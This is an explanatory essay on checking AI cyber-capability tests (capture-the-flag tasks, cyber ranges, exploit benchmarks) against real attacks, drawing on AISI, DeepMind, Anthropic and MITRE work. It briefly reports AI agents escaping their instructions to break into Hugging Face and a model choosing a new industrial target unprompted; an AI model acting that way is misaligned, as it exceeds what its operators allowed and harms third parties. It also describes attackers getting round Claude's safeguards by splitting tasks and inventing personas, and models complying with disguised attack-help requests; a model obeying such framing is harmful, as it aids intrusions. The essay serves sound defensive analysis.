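# Checking AI Cyber Evaluations Against Real Attacks

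## Capability tests, predicted effects and threat intelligence

AI developers and government institutes use capability evaluations to test how well AI models can attack computer systems. They run these tests under controlled conditions, often before a model's release. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, describes how the Forum's members use the results. A company defines in advance a level of capability that it would consider dangerous, and adds safeguards once its tests suggest that a model has reached that level. For cyberattacks, most members watch for models that significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and for models that can carry out a whole attack with no human involved.

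People test AI systems' cyber capabilities because they worry about attacks on real organisations. Any claim about those attacks based on a test score is an inference, and the way to check it is to compare it with what attackers later do.

### Test results, predictions and observed attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. This is a test result from a setting that AISI built, and AISI can run the test again.

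Predicted effects are claims about how real attacks will change because a capability exists. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made several in a forecast reaching to 2027. It judged it highly likely that the spread of AI tools would give more states and other groups the means to break into networks. UKAuthority's *NCSC sounds warning over AI threat to critical national infrastructure* reports that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use in attacks had already shrunk to days, and that the NCSC thought AI would almost certainly shrink it further.

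The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent and separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Someone detected and investigated these attacks and concluded that AI had played a part.

Any of these statements can be true while the others are false, though they are easy to confuse. Criminals may never use a model that can break into a test network, and attackers may do serious damage with one that would have failed the same test. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.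 He still told organisations to strengthen their defences, which is reasonable, since they can act on a prediction before anyone has confirmed it as long as they remember that it is a prediction.

### What the tests measure

The simplest tests are sets of multiple-choice or open-ended questions, scored by the share of correct answers. A high score suggests that the model knows the material, but is weak evidence that the model can use it. Sometimes the score is weak evidence even of knowledge, because the questions may have been in the model's training data, a problem called contamination.

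In a capture-the-flag task (CTF), the model works in an isolated environment, where it must find a weakness in a target system and exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. That figure is an average over repeated attempts at one set of puzzles, with a fixed limit on how much text the model may read and write. It is not the model's chance of breaking into a company, because the designer of a CTF gives the model a solvable problem and tells it what to look for, and real attackers have no such help. Results also depend heavily on difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that placed in the top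 3% of a high-school-level competition and solved nothing in a professional one.

AISI also converts results on short tasks of this kind into a time horizon, the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, given a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per task and provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection. The estimate depends heavily on that resemblance. The collection also can't show how much further Mythos Preview's ability extends, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the model solved all six every time. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater,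 co-founder of the security company Armadin, calls the public benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin has a commercial interest in that view because it sells AI-driven security testing, but AISI's figures also suggest that existing tests are reaching their limits.

Exploit benchmarks test a narrower skill. They give the model a software flaw and check whether it can produce an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. CyberGym, one widely used benchmark, gives credit when the model produces an input that triggers a known flaw in real software. ExploitBench, which features in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), requires a working end-to-end exploit, which is much harder than making a program misbehave. Neither benchmark requires the model to choose a victim, get into the victim's network or avoid notice once inside.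 Bengio and colleagues also point out that results from tests where the model can read a program's source code don't reliably carry over to cases where an attacker can't.

A cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out an attack of many steps, comes closest to a real operation. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview on it, the model completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The average doesn't show how often a model finishes, since a model could average 22 steps without ever reaching the end. Because ten attempts is a small sample, the standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from roughly 7% to 65%. The range had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms.

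Zero Energy, the range from December 2026, is a tougher test. Automated protection software runs on its machines, and AISI planted no route for the model to find. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the tally: GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that went to completion, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. (The figure of five hours in some headlines is its fastest run.)

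Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons this result looks stronger than it is: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human team was responding to the intrusion, one of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake let the models start closer to their goal than AISI intended. But AISI also thinks that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could have improved the results, and it calls the findings a floor. There is no sound way to combine these factors into a single number for real networks.

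### Uplift

All of these evaluations test a model working alone, but many attackers will be people using a model. For them, the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more attackers achieve with AI than they would without it. Researchers can measure uplift with a controlled trial, in which they give one group of people an AI model and another group ordinary tools such as a search engine, and set both the same task. If 10 of 50 novices finish with the search engine and 25 of 50 finish with the model (invented numbers), the uplift on that task is 50% minus 20%, or 30 percentage points.

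A very capable model can give an expert almost no uplift on a job the expert already does well, while a weaker model can greatly help a beginner. Performance on a cyber range therefore doesn't show how much uplift a model would give, and AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. The Frontier Model Forum also raises the question, which has no agreed answer yet, of whether a little help to each of thousands of novices matters more than a great deal of help to one group planning a single large attack.

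### The attack chain, MITRE's catalogue and threat intelligence

Connecting a test to real attacks requires a way to describe attacks. One is the attack chain, the sequence of stages from choosing a target to achieving the attacker's aim. In the version that Bengio and colleagues use, attackers identify targets and weaknesses, develop and deploy the means of attack, then keep their access long enough to steal data or destroy systems. Some stages are bottlenecks, meaning that their cost or difficulty limits the whole attack, so help there matters far more than help elsewhere. For example, a model that makes a two-day job instant saves little time overall if the attacker then spends a month waiting for a way in.

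For finer detail, analysts use ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour kept by the American non-profit organisation MITRE. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the reason for an action and a technique as how the attacker does it. For example, an attacker whose tactic is to get login credentials might use the technique of extracting stored credentials from a machine. Sub-techniques are more specific versions of techniques, and procedures are the particular ways in which real attackers have carried out either. The tactics have no fixed order and an attack need not include them all, whereas the Cyber Kill Chain, an older model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into ordered phases. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 edition for company networks contains 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. That edition also added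 an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to its list of known campaigns.

MITRE builds the catalogue mainly from public threat intelligence and incident reports. Threat intelligence is collected and assessed information about attackers, their methods and their operations. IEEE's *Cyber threat intelligence* uses a list of malicious internet addresses as an example of unassessed data. Data becomes intelligence only when an analyst judges who is likely to attack whom, and by what techniques. The raw material includes malware samples, records of network traffic, discussions on criminal forums and the findings of people who clean up after break-ins. For AI, it also includes provider logs, which are an AI company's own records of what users asked its models to do.

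### One turn of the cycle

The work has four steps: test, predict, measure, revise. A small case shows how they fit together. Every number in it is invented.

A new model writes working exploits for 60% of the recently patched flaws in a benchmark, up from 20% for its predecessor. This matters because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and many organisations take days or weeks to install it. An attacker who can write the exploit quickly can use it against those organisations until they install the patch.

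Analysts now predict that the gap between a patch and the first recorded attack will shorten, because they think writing exploits is the bottleneck in this kind of attack. Among flaws that attackers use at all, the median gap has been 12 days and was already falling by about a day every six months, so their baseline, the level they would expect without the new model, is 11 days for the coming half-year. They put a 70% probability on the median falling to 6 days or fewer. Before the half-year starts, they write down this prediction, which flaws will count, and whose records they will use to check it.

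Six months later they measure. The median is 9 days.

The prediction failed. The gap was 2 days shorter than the baseline, and the analysts had expected it to be at least 5 days shorter. A 70% forecast should miss three times in ten, so one miss is little evidence about the analysts' judgement. Few attackers may have taken up the model yet. Exploit-writing may not have been the bottleneck, and finding unpatched victims may take as long as it did before. The earliest attacks may also have gone unnoticed, in which case the true gap is shorter than 9 days and the prediction was closer than it looks. These explanations call for different responses, and the analysts can look for evidence on each, for instance in provider logs.

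Suppose they find little besides signs of slow adoption. They might cut the expected effect from 5 days to 3. Cutting it to 2 would rely too much on a single half-year of data, especially if attackers are still adopting the model. The next baseline is 10 days, so the new forecast would be 7 days. Before waiting again, they might also add a test of how well models find vulnerable targets, since they are now less sure where the bottleneck is.

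The analysts need all of this. With only the test, they would know that exploit-writing had improved, but not whether attackers had noticed or anyone had been harmed. Mathur quotes AISI on what still separates a result in a controlled test from use by a real adversary: safeguards and monitoring on the models, the need to get into a network first, and security teams who may be watching. Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda similarly complain that capability tests in general leave out whether attackers adopt a model and what damage follows.

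If the analysts had relied only on attack reports, they would have learned of the change months after it began, and only from attacks that somebody noticed. They would also have struggled to identify the cause, since a rise in recorded attacks may come from AI, better detection or something unrelated.

Even people with the best access make wrong forecasts in this field. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. AISI learned that its forecast was wrong as soon as it ran the test, but a wrong forecast about attackers can stand for much longer because somebody has to collect the evidence against it.

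## Describing tests and attacks in the same terms

The analysts in the invented example could easily match their test to real attacks because both involved exploits for patched flaws. Usually, descriptions of tests and attacks have little in common. A test report might give a model's success rate on "medium" hacking puzzles, while an incident report describes spies breaking into thirty organisations. A reader who has only those two facts can't tell whether the test covered anything the spies did.

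Researchers can deal with this problem by coding, which means breaking both the test task and the attack into individual actions and labeling each action from the same list. The labels are usually an ATT&CK technique and a stage of the attack chain. The actions are those a model must take to pass the test, or those investigators found that the attacker took. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published large projects of this kind. DeepMind's researchers used attacks to choose tests, while Anthropic's researchers coded a year of misuse of their own models.

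### DeepMind's route from attacks to tests

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argued in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that defenders can't work out what to do from a good score on a hacking puzzle. They wanted to know how much AI lowers the cost of each part of an attack, since defenders can act on that.

The researchers first chose which attacks to study. They analysed records from Google's Threat Intelligence Group of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of break-ins from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. Many of the attempts to use AI were modest, such as asking a model about a published flaw. The researchers then drew up seven representative attack chains: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a service with traffic until it stops working), interception of traffic between two parties, two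 common attacks on websites called SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and zero-day attacks, which use flaws that nobody has yet disclosed or patched. They compare this collection to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation, except that it would track the cost of carrying out typical attacks instead of the price of bread and rent.

Rodriguez and colleagues favoured attacks that are common, that do serious damage and that AI seemed likely to help with. The last criterion makes sense for designing tests, but it means their selection can't show what share of all attacks AI affects. Their categories also overlap. They list a 2024 ransomware attack on the lender LoanDepot under phishing, although ransomware belongs to their malware category. To produce comparable counts, people classifying attacks need a rule for such cases, such as listing every attack under the method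 that first got the attacker in.

The researchers next looked for bottlenecks in the seven stages of Lockheed Martin's kill chain: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malware or exploit), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (directing the malware from outside) and actions on objectives, such as theft or sabotage. They studied Mandiant's reconstructions of past attacks, then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry, without AI. For each stage, the experts estimated direct expenses and the working days that a Google specialist of medium skill would need. The researchers converted the days to dollars using a salary of $500,000, and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

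Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen cases and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven cases and took 19%. Installation took only 3%, so an AI model that made it free would barely change the cost of these attacks. However, a single case can change these estimates greatly. Actions on objectives cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the SolarWinds espionage campaign. The thirteen attacks were also exceptionally damaging, and everyday crime may have different bottlenecks.

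The third step was to find tests for the skills needed to get past these bottlenecks. Rodriguez and colleagues took 50 challenges from an unpublished collection by Pattern Labs, a company that builds AI security tests, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. In some challenges, the model must find and exploit a flaw in a single machine or service. In others, it must work without setting off detection software, or reach a goal somewhere in a simulated network.

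Finally, they ran the tests. In principle, this step should produce a "cost differential score", which combines the time a model takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user needs and how easily it can repeat the job on other targets. But they mainly published success rates, along with a heat map of where savings look possible. Success rates alone don't measure savings, because a model that solves 30% of tasks could save an attacker a lot of work, or none if the attacker has to check every failed attempt by hand.

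### The 2025 results and the verdict

The model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could issue 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often made simple syntax errors or kept trying small variations on an approach that had already failed.

The model solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and attribution, 30% on writing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. Those percentages fit 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16 challenges, which add up to exactly 11 of 50. If this breakdown is right, the difference between 11% and 6% means almost nothing, because the model solved one challenge in each of those two categories.

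Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that existing tests neglect reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access to a system after breaking in), and that AI shows significant potential in all three. Their results support this for evasion but not for information gathering, so the case for reconnaissance depends on the recorded misuse, in which attackers were already using models to research their targets.

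*Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) concluded overall that the models of early 2025, in isolation, were "unlikely to enable breakthrough capabilities for threat actors". Models have since improved considerably, as AISI's results with Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra show. The scores behind that conclusion, including the 11 of 50, are therefore not evidence of what models can do today.

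Rodriguez and colleagues also judged that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets, and this judgment has held up better. enikos.gr's *Google* (2026) quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's Threat Intelligence Group, as saying in November 2026 that recent AI-driven attacks exploit unfixed problems at far greater speed and scale, without relying on pioneering methods. He works for the same company as the researchers, so this isn't independent confirmation. The researchers never defined a breakthrough, so it would be hard to say when their verdict on breakthroughs stopped being true, if it has.

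### Anthropic's coding of 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, identified the attacker behaviour in each summary and matched it to techniques in version 18 of ATT&CK. The resulting 13,873 observations covered 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in the catalogue at the time.

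Working from summaries saves time but loses anything they omit, and a long summary will yield more techniques than a short one about the same behaviour. The 832 accounts are also not a representative sample of attackers, because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to code and an AI company sees only its own users.

Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks, with 69% using it to develop tools, nearly always malware, and 65% using it to disguise files or code. Only 6.5% (54 accounts) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a victim's network.

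Guru and colleagues also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It is the sum of three parts:

- **Threat (0 to 35 points):** how clearly the person intends harm, how skilled they are, what threat intelligence links them to, and how they try to avoid detection.
- **Vulnerability (0 to 35 points):** how far the model could help with the harm requested, and how the person reached the model. Coding agents and programmatic access score highest because they can automate actions.
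- **Impact (0 to 30 points):** the actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. Guru and colleagues add them, because multiplication gives zero if any factor is zero. Suppose somebody has used Claude to write working malware but no victim has been found, and the case scores 30 for threat, 25 for vulnerability and 0 for impact (invented numbers). The product is 0, and an investigator who sorted cases by it would ignore this person. The sum is 55. However, the sum measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so analysts can't use a rising average score to measure rising harm.

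The share of accounts scored at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Over the same period, observations of account discovery, in which an attacker looks for user accounts on a system, rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out inside victims' networks.

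The techniques changed much less than the scores rose. The most common techniques hardly changed, and early stages still dominated at the end of the year. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in scores. Some of their other findings may partly reflect how they built the score. For example, accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored 10.5 points higher on average than the rest, but lateral movement is among the activities with the highest risk weight in their scoring.

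Their most useful finding for anyone who codes attacks is that the number of techniques is a poor guide to the attacker. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27 squared). The number also varied little with skill. The least capable actors in the data averaged about 16 techniques and the most capable about 20, according to TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, an opinion piece by a director at the security company Cribl. This is probably because the model knows the techniques, so a beginner no longer has to learn them one by one.

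The extreme case is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group that attacked about 30 organisations in September 2025. MITRE considers the group probably linked to China. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques and got the maximum score of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more techniques. GTG-1002 differed from them because it had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to standard security-testing tools, so that the model could run commands and decide what to try next.

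### The coverage table

Labeling tests and attacks from the same list lets a coder compare them directly. The table below compares the techniques that Rodriguez and colleagues list as representative of their 50 challenges with the techniques used in attacks. The attacks come from Rodriguez and colleagues' examples of recorded misuse, the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, and MITRE's entry on GTG-1002.

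The table adds two rows to the seven-stage chain, evasion and lateral movement. Evasion has a separate row because it can happen at any stage, and lateral movement has one because the chain has no stage for it. DeepMind's list places the relevant technique under installation, where a reader could easily miss it, yet lateral movement was the behaviour that best distinguished high-risk accounts in Anthropic's data.

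| Attack stage | Tested | Seen in attacks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Scanning networks, gathering details of machines | Scanning networks, researching targets' staff and known flaws | Scanning |
| Weaponization | Writing malware and exploits | Writing malware and exploits, inventing company profiles | Writing malware and exploits |
| Delivery | Attacks through web pages, interception of traffic | Phishing, fraudulent business emails | None |
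| Exploitation | Flaws in web applications, encryption and memory handling | Flaws in a public web server | Web flaws, but different kinds |
| Installation | Altering system processes | Creating hidden accounts, adding plug-ins | Same aim, different techniques |
| Lateral movement | Exploiting remote services | Exploiting remote services, using stolen credentials | Exploiting remote services |
| Command and control | Sending traffic through ordinary protocols | Building remote-control tools | Unclear |
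| Actions on objectives | Automated theft of data | Automated theft of data, finding sensitive documents | Automated theft of data |
| Evasion (any stage) | Avoiding detection software | Disguising code, disabling security tools | Avoiding detection |

An entry under "tested" means only that somebody ran a test, which the model may have failed. An entry under "seen in attacks" can mean as little as an attacker asking for help. MITRE makes a useful distinction in ATLAS, its separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It labels a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Analysts who classify AI-assisted attacks could similarly separate requests for help from actions against a real victim.

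Tests also need to be graded, because answering a question about a technique shouldn't count the same as carrying it out. Rodriguez and colleagues note that MITRE's OCCULT framework for testing AI models includes a multiple-choice benchmark on offensive tactics.

Some techniques appear in tests but not in known attacks. For example, DeepMind's challenges include side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes, but none of the published examples of misuse resembles this. Attackers may have easier options, such as stealing a password, or they may not yet have learned to use models this way. They may also be doing it without anyone noticing, so analysts should search provider logs and incident records for this technique. If they find nothing, they should expect little effect in the near future but keep running the test, since it may give early warning.

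Phishing appears in real attacks but not in the list of tested techniques, probably because a realistic test requires deceiving people. It is one of DeepMind's seven attack chains, and the recorded misuse includes attackers using AI to make fraudulent business emails more persuasive. Evaluators should build a phishing test that measures uplift, because attackers may be using a model for convenience without catching more victims than before.

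**Tested and seen.** These rows allow a comparison, but the coder still has to check that the tests and attacks are similarly difficult. For example, among the accounts that Anthropic banned, 560 used Claude to develop malware, and Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded at 30% of DeepMind's malware challenges. These figures are for different models, and much of what the attackers wanted may have been easier than the challenges.

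Techniques that are neither tested in evaluations nor seen in attacks involving AI won't appear in the table unless the coder also draws on attacks that didn't involve AI. Guru and colleagues found that some techniques common in ordinary attacks, such as manipulating a victim's cloud infrastructure, were rare in their data. These techniques deserve their own rows because attackers already value them, and AI use is starting so low that an increase would be easy to spot.

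The number of filled cells does not measure coverage, because some missing tests matter more than others. If DeepMind's cost estimates are roughly right, a missing test for weaponization matters more than one for installation. Even entries in every row do not show that a model can complete an attack, since failure at a single stage can stop it.

### What a list of techniques leaves out

Two attacks can have identical lists of techniques and still be very different. The TechRadar piece gives the example of someone who looks up accounts, obtains credentials, moves to another system and gathers data there. This looks like an intrusion if it happens in quick succession, but it could be an administrator's routine work if it is spread over several days. ATT&CK names the actions but has no place for their order or timing, so a coder should number the actions and record when each began and ended.

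ATT&CK also lacks a way to record autonomy. Guru and colleagues could map all 13,873 of their observations to it, but it had no entry for an AI model running a whole sequence of stages or deciding mid-attack where to go next. They have been discussing this with MITRE, and the October 2026 edition adds what MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". These additions help, but they still describe individual actions. The degree of human involvement can vary for any action in the catalogue, so it should be recorded in a separate field.

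Analysts disagree about what autonomy means. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* describes an intrusion in which the AI identified a neighbouring network of industrial control systems without being asked to. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* covers the same case and calls AI-enabled attacks "not yet autonomous". Both can be right, since a model may notice an opportunity unprompted while a person directs the operation. Google's threat tracker rates autonomy on a scale, and enikos.gr reports that the threat reached Stage 5 in November 2026, which means AI models carry out several steps of an attack with at least one human operator involved. But one rating for the whole threat is too coarse for coding, because autonomy can change from one action to the next.

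A workable scale for single actions could ask who decided on the action and who performed it:

- **0:** A person did everything.
- **1:** The AI gave advice or wrote code, and a person used it.
- **2:** The AI carried out an action that a person had chosen.
- **3:** The AI chose and carried out the action, in pursuit of a goal that a person had set.
- **4:** The AI also chose the goal.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes GTG-1002's operations as having "minimal human oversight". On this scale, much of the scanning and exploration would score a 3. The final transfer of stolen data would score a 2, because Guru and colleagues report that a person directed it.

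Two more fields are necessary. Model access records which model the attacker or tester used, through what interface, with what supporting software, and whether its safeguards were working. The interface alone says little, as 80% of the accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude Code. The field for defences records what stood in the way, including software that blocks attacks and people who respond to alarms. The three fields show how far AISI's hardest test was from a real campaign, even though both involved an AI model working its way through a network:

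| Field | Zero Energy test | GTG-1002 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The model worked alone | The model chose many actions; people set the strategy and directed the final theft |
| Model access | Safeguards off | Safeguards on; the attackers got round them by splitting up the work and inventing personas |
| Defences present | Automated protection software, no human team | Different at each of about 30 targets |

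The defences in real attacks will often be unknown. Coders should record these as "unknown", because a later reader could take an empty cell to mean there were no defences.

Anyone who codes tests or attacks using ATT&CK should also record which edition they used. In April 2026, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment. Guru and colleagues had found Defense Evasion in 84.4% of their accounts, and dividing that figure between the new tactics requires going back to the underlying techniques. Coders who keep a short description of every action can recode the actions when ATT&CK changes.

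### Checking that two coders agree

Coding involves judgement, so two competent teams can code the same attack quite differently. For the GTG-1002 campaign, Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques, while MITRE lists 26. Guru and colleagues single out three techniques, one each for remote logins, exploiting remote services and archiving stolen data, and none of them is on MITRE's list. MITRE's list also has no lateral movement techniques, although its description of the campaign mentions lateral movement.

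Some of the disagreement comes from differences in sources and catalogue versions rather than judgement. MITRE cites Anthropic's public report, whereas Guru and colleagues work at Anthropic and could draw on the company's own investigation. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, a machine-readable copy of its list, also shows that MITRE used version 19 of the catalogue, one version later than Guru and colleagues used. But at least one difference looks like a choice between labels. Guru and colleagues write that the attackers "staged and compressed" stolen records, and they list the technique for archiving data, whereas MITRE lists the technique for gathering data in one place before removing it. Requiring coders to record both actions would remove this difference.

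In a fair check, two coders get the same evidence, the same edition of the catalogue and the same written rules, and work without seeing each other's answers. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which they agree, but this is misleading for rare techniques. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 accounts used AI for lateral movement (the numbers are invented). Both say yes for 8 accounts and no for 82, only the first says yes for 5, and only the second says yes for the other 5. They agree on 90% of all the accounts, but on only 8 of the 18 where at least one of them saw lateral movement.

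Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each coder said yes to 13% of the accounts. If they had done so at random, they would both have said yes 0.13 × 0.13 = 1.7% of the time and both said no 0.87 × 0.87 = 75.7% of the time, so chance agreement is about 77%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), or about 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. No pass mark applies to every study, but 0.56 is too low for analysts to trust a small change in how common lateral movement is. Weighted kappa is better for the autonomy scale because it treats a disagreement between 2 and 3 as less serious than one between 0 and 4.

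After calculating kappa, the coders should discuss the cases they disagreed on, rewrite the rules and try again on new cases. The water utility case would be a good test of the rules for autonomy, because coders would have to decide whether a model that points out a new target has chosen a goal.

People also need to check coding by AI models. In Anthropic's study, for example, Claude graded people's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. Human coders should code a sample independently, because a model that is run twice may make the same mistake both times. If agreement stays low after several rounds, the coders can drop the sub-techniques and compare only techniques, or only stages. This loses detail but gives them counts they can defend.

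## Turning a test result into a prediction that can fail

After coders have described a test and an attack in the same terms, someone still has to decide what the test result means for future attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that inferring a high risk directly from a high score leaves out most of the necessary analysis.

### What a capability score leaves out

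Risk assessors usually identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will happen and how much damage it will do. According to Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco, benchmark designers identify the hazard when they choose a capability to test. The score helps estimate how often the hazard will happen, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works, but it doesn't help estimate the damage.

They think researchers have made this mistake before. Since 2013, researchers have known that tiny, carefully calculated changes to a picture can make image-recognition software misidentify it. The paper that drew attention to the problem has more than 18,000 citations, yet there are hardly any documented cases of criminals using the method to do harm. People who want to fool a camera tend to use simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

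Lukošiūtė and Swanda's other example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in 2023, though one might have expected a flood after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, since it could write fluent emails in seconds. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. This suggests that phishers needed free addresses more than help with writing. The evidence is fairly weak, because the figures count attacks, not victims, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that slow adoption could produce the same pattern.

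Researchers may also have been testing the wrong skill. Cormac Herley has argued that scammers make their emails obviously suspicious on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test that scores emails on how convincing they are measures a skill these scammers don't want.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda therefore add two sets of questions to the capability score. The adoption questions are whether the AI saves attackers money, lets them attack many more victims at once, is usable by people with little expertise, and gets past defences at least as well as existing methods. The impact questions are who would adopt the AI and how much harm they want to do, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who couldn't have attacked anyone before.

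### The case study

Lukošiūtė and Swanda tried this out on ordinary chat assistants. AI companies' reports showed attackers asking for help with small jobs, such as fixing a bug in a script, whereas many benchmarks test whether a model can hack something by itself. The researchers therefore wrote 100 requests for this kind of help, based on common ATT&CK techniques and worded so that the purpose wasn't obvious. They gave the requests to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

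The models complied with 90% to 99% of the requests. Claude's answers were correct 55% of the time, GPT-4's 52% and Gemini's 33%. On blunter requests from an existing benchmark, such as for instructions to hack someone's account, the same models complied only 8% to 34% of the time. A developer who tested refusals with blunt requests alone would badly underestimate how much help a careful attacker could get.

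Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate despite a 90% compliance rate. They thought that chat assistants made attackers somewhat faster but didn't let them attack far more victims or do anything new, and that people still needed technical knowledge to use the answers.

That rating is plausible for the models of the time, which are now long out of date. But it has no number or date, so no later event could have proved it wrong. It also rests on two people's judgement, and none of their 100 requests covered getting into a network or moving between machines inside one. They did describe developments that would worry them more, including freely available tools that automate a ransomware attack after the break-in. A statement like that could become a prediction if it had a date and a way of measuring it.

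### Tests as early warning

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, so evaluators should test as many as they can and treat the results as an early warning. On this view, attack data can't provide that warning because it only exists once there are victims. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their framework probably misses important factors, but reply that researchers have limited time and need some way to decide which defences to work on first.

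The objection is a good reason to keep testing, but tests don't always give a warning of AI-driven intrusions in time. No model finished AISI's range The Last Ones until Mythos Preview did in April 2026. At least six months earlier, GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The group didn't need a model that could finish a range alone, because people set the strategy and stepped in when necessary.

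A high score is a reason to make a prediction, but a low score doesn't prove safety. Whatever the score, people need to write down a prediction that they can later check.

### A template for predictions

A checkable prediction has nine fields. Leaving any of them out makes it easier to claim success afterwards, or harder to learn from failure.

- **Actor:** who will carry out the attacks, and how skilled they are. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face after, as enikos.gr describes it, escaping their instructions. That would have confirmed a forecast that "AI will hack a company", even if the forecaster had been thinking of criminals.
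- **Model access:** which version of which model the attackers can use, and with what safeguards. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to roughly 50 companies. Without this field, a forecaster might see no attacks and conclude that a model is harmless when criminals simply can't get it.
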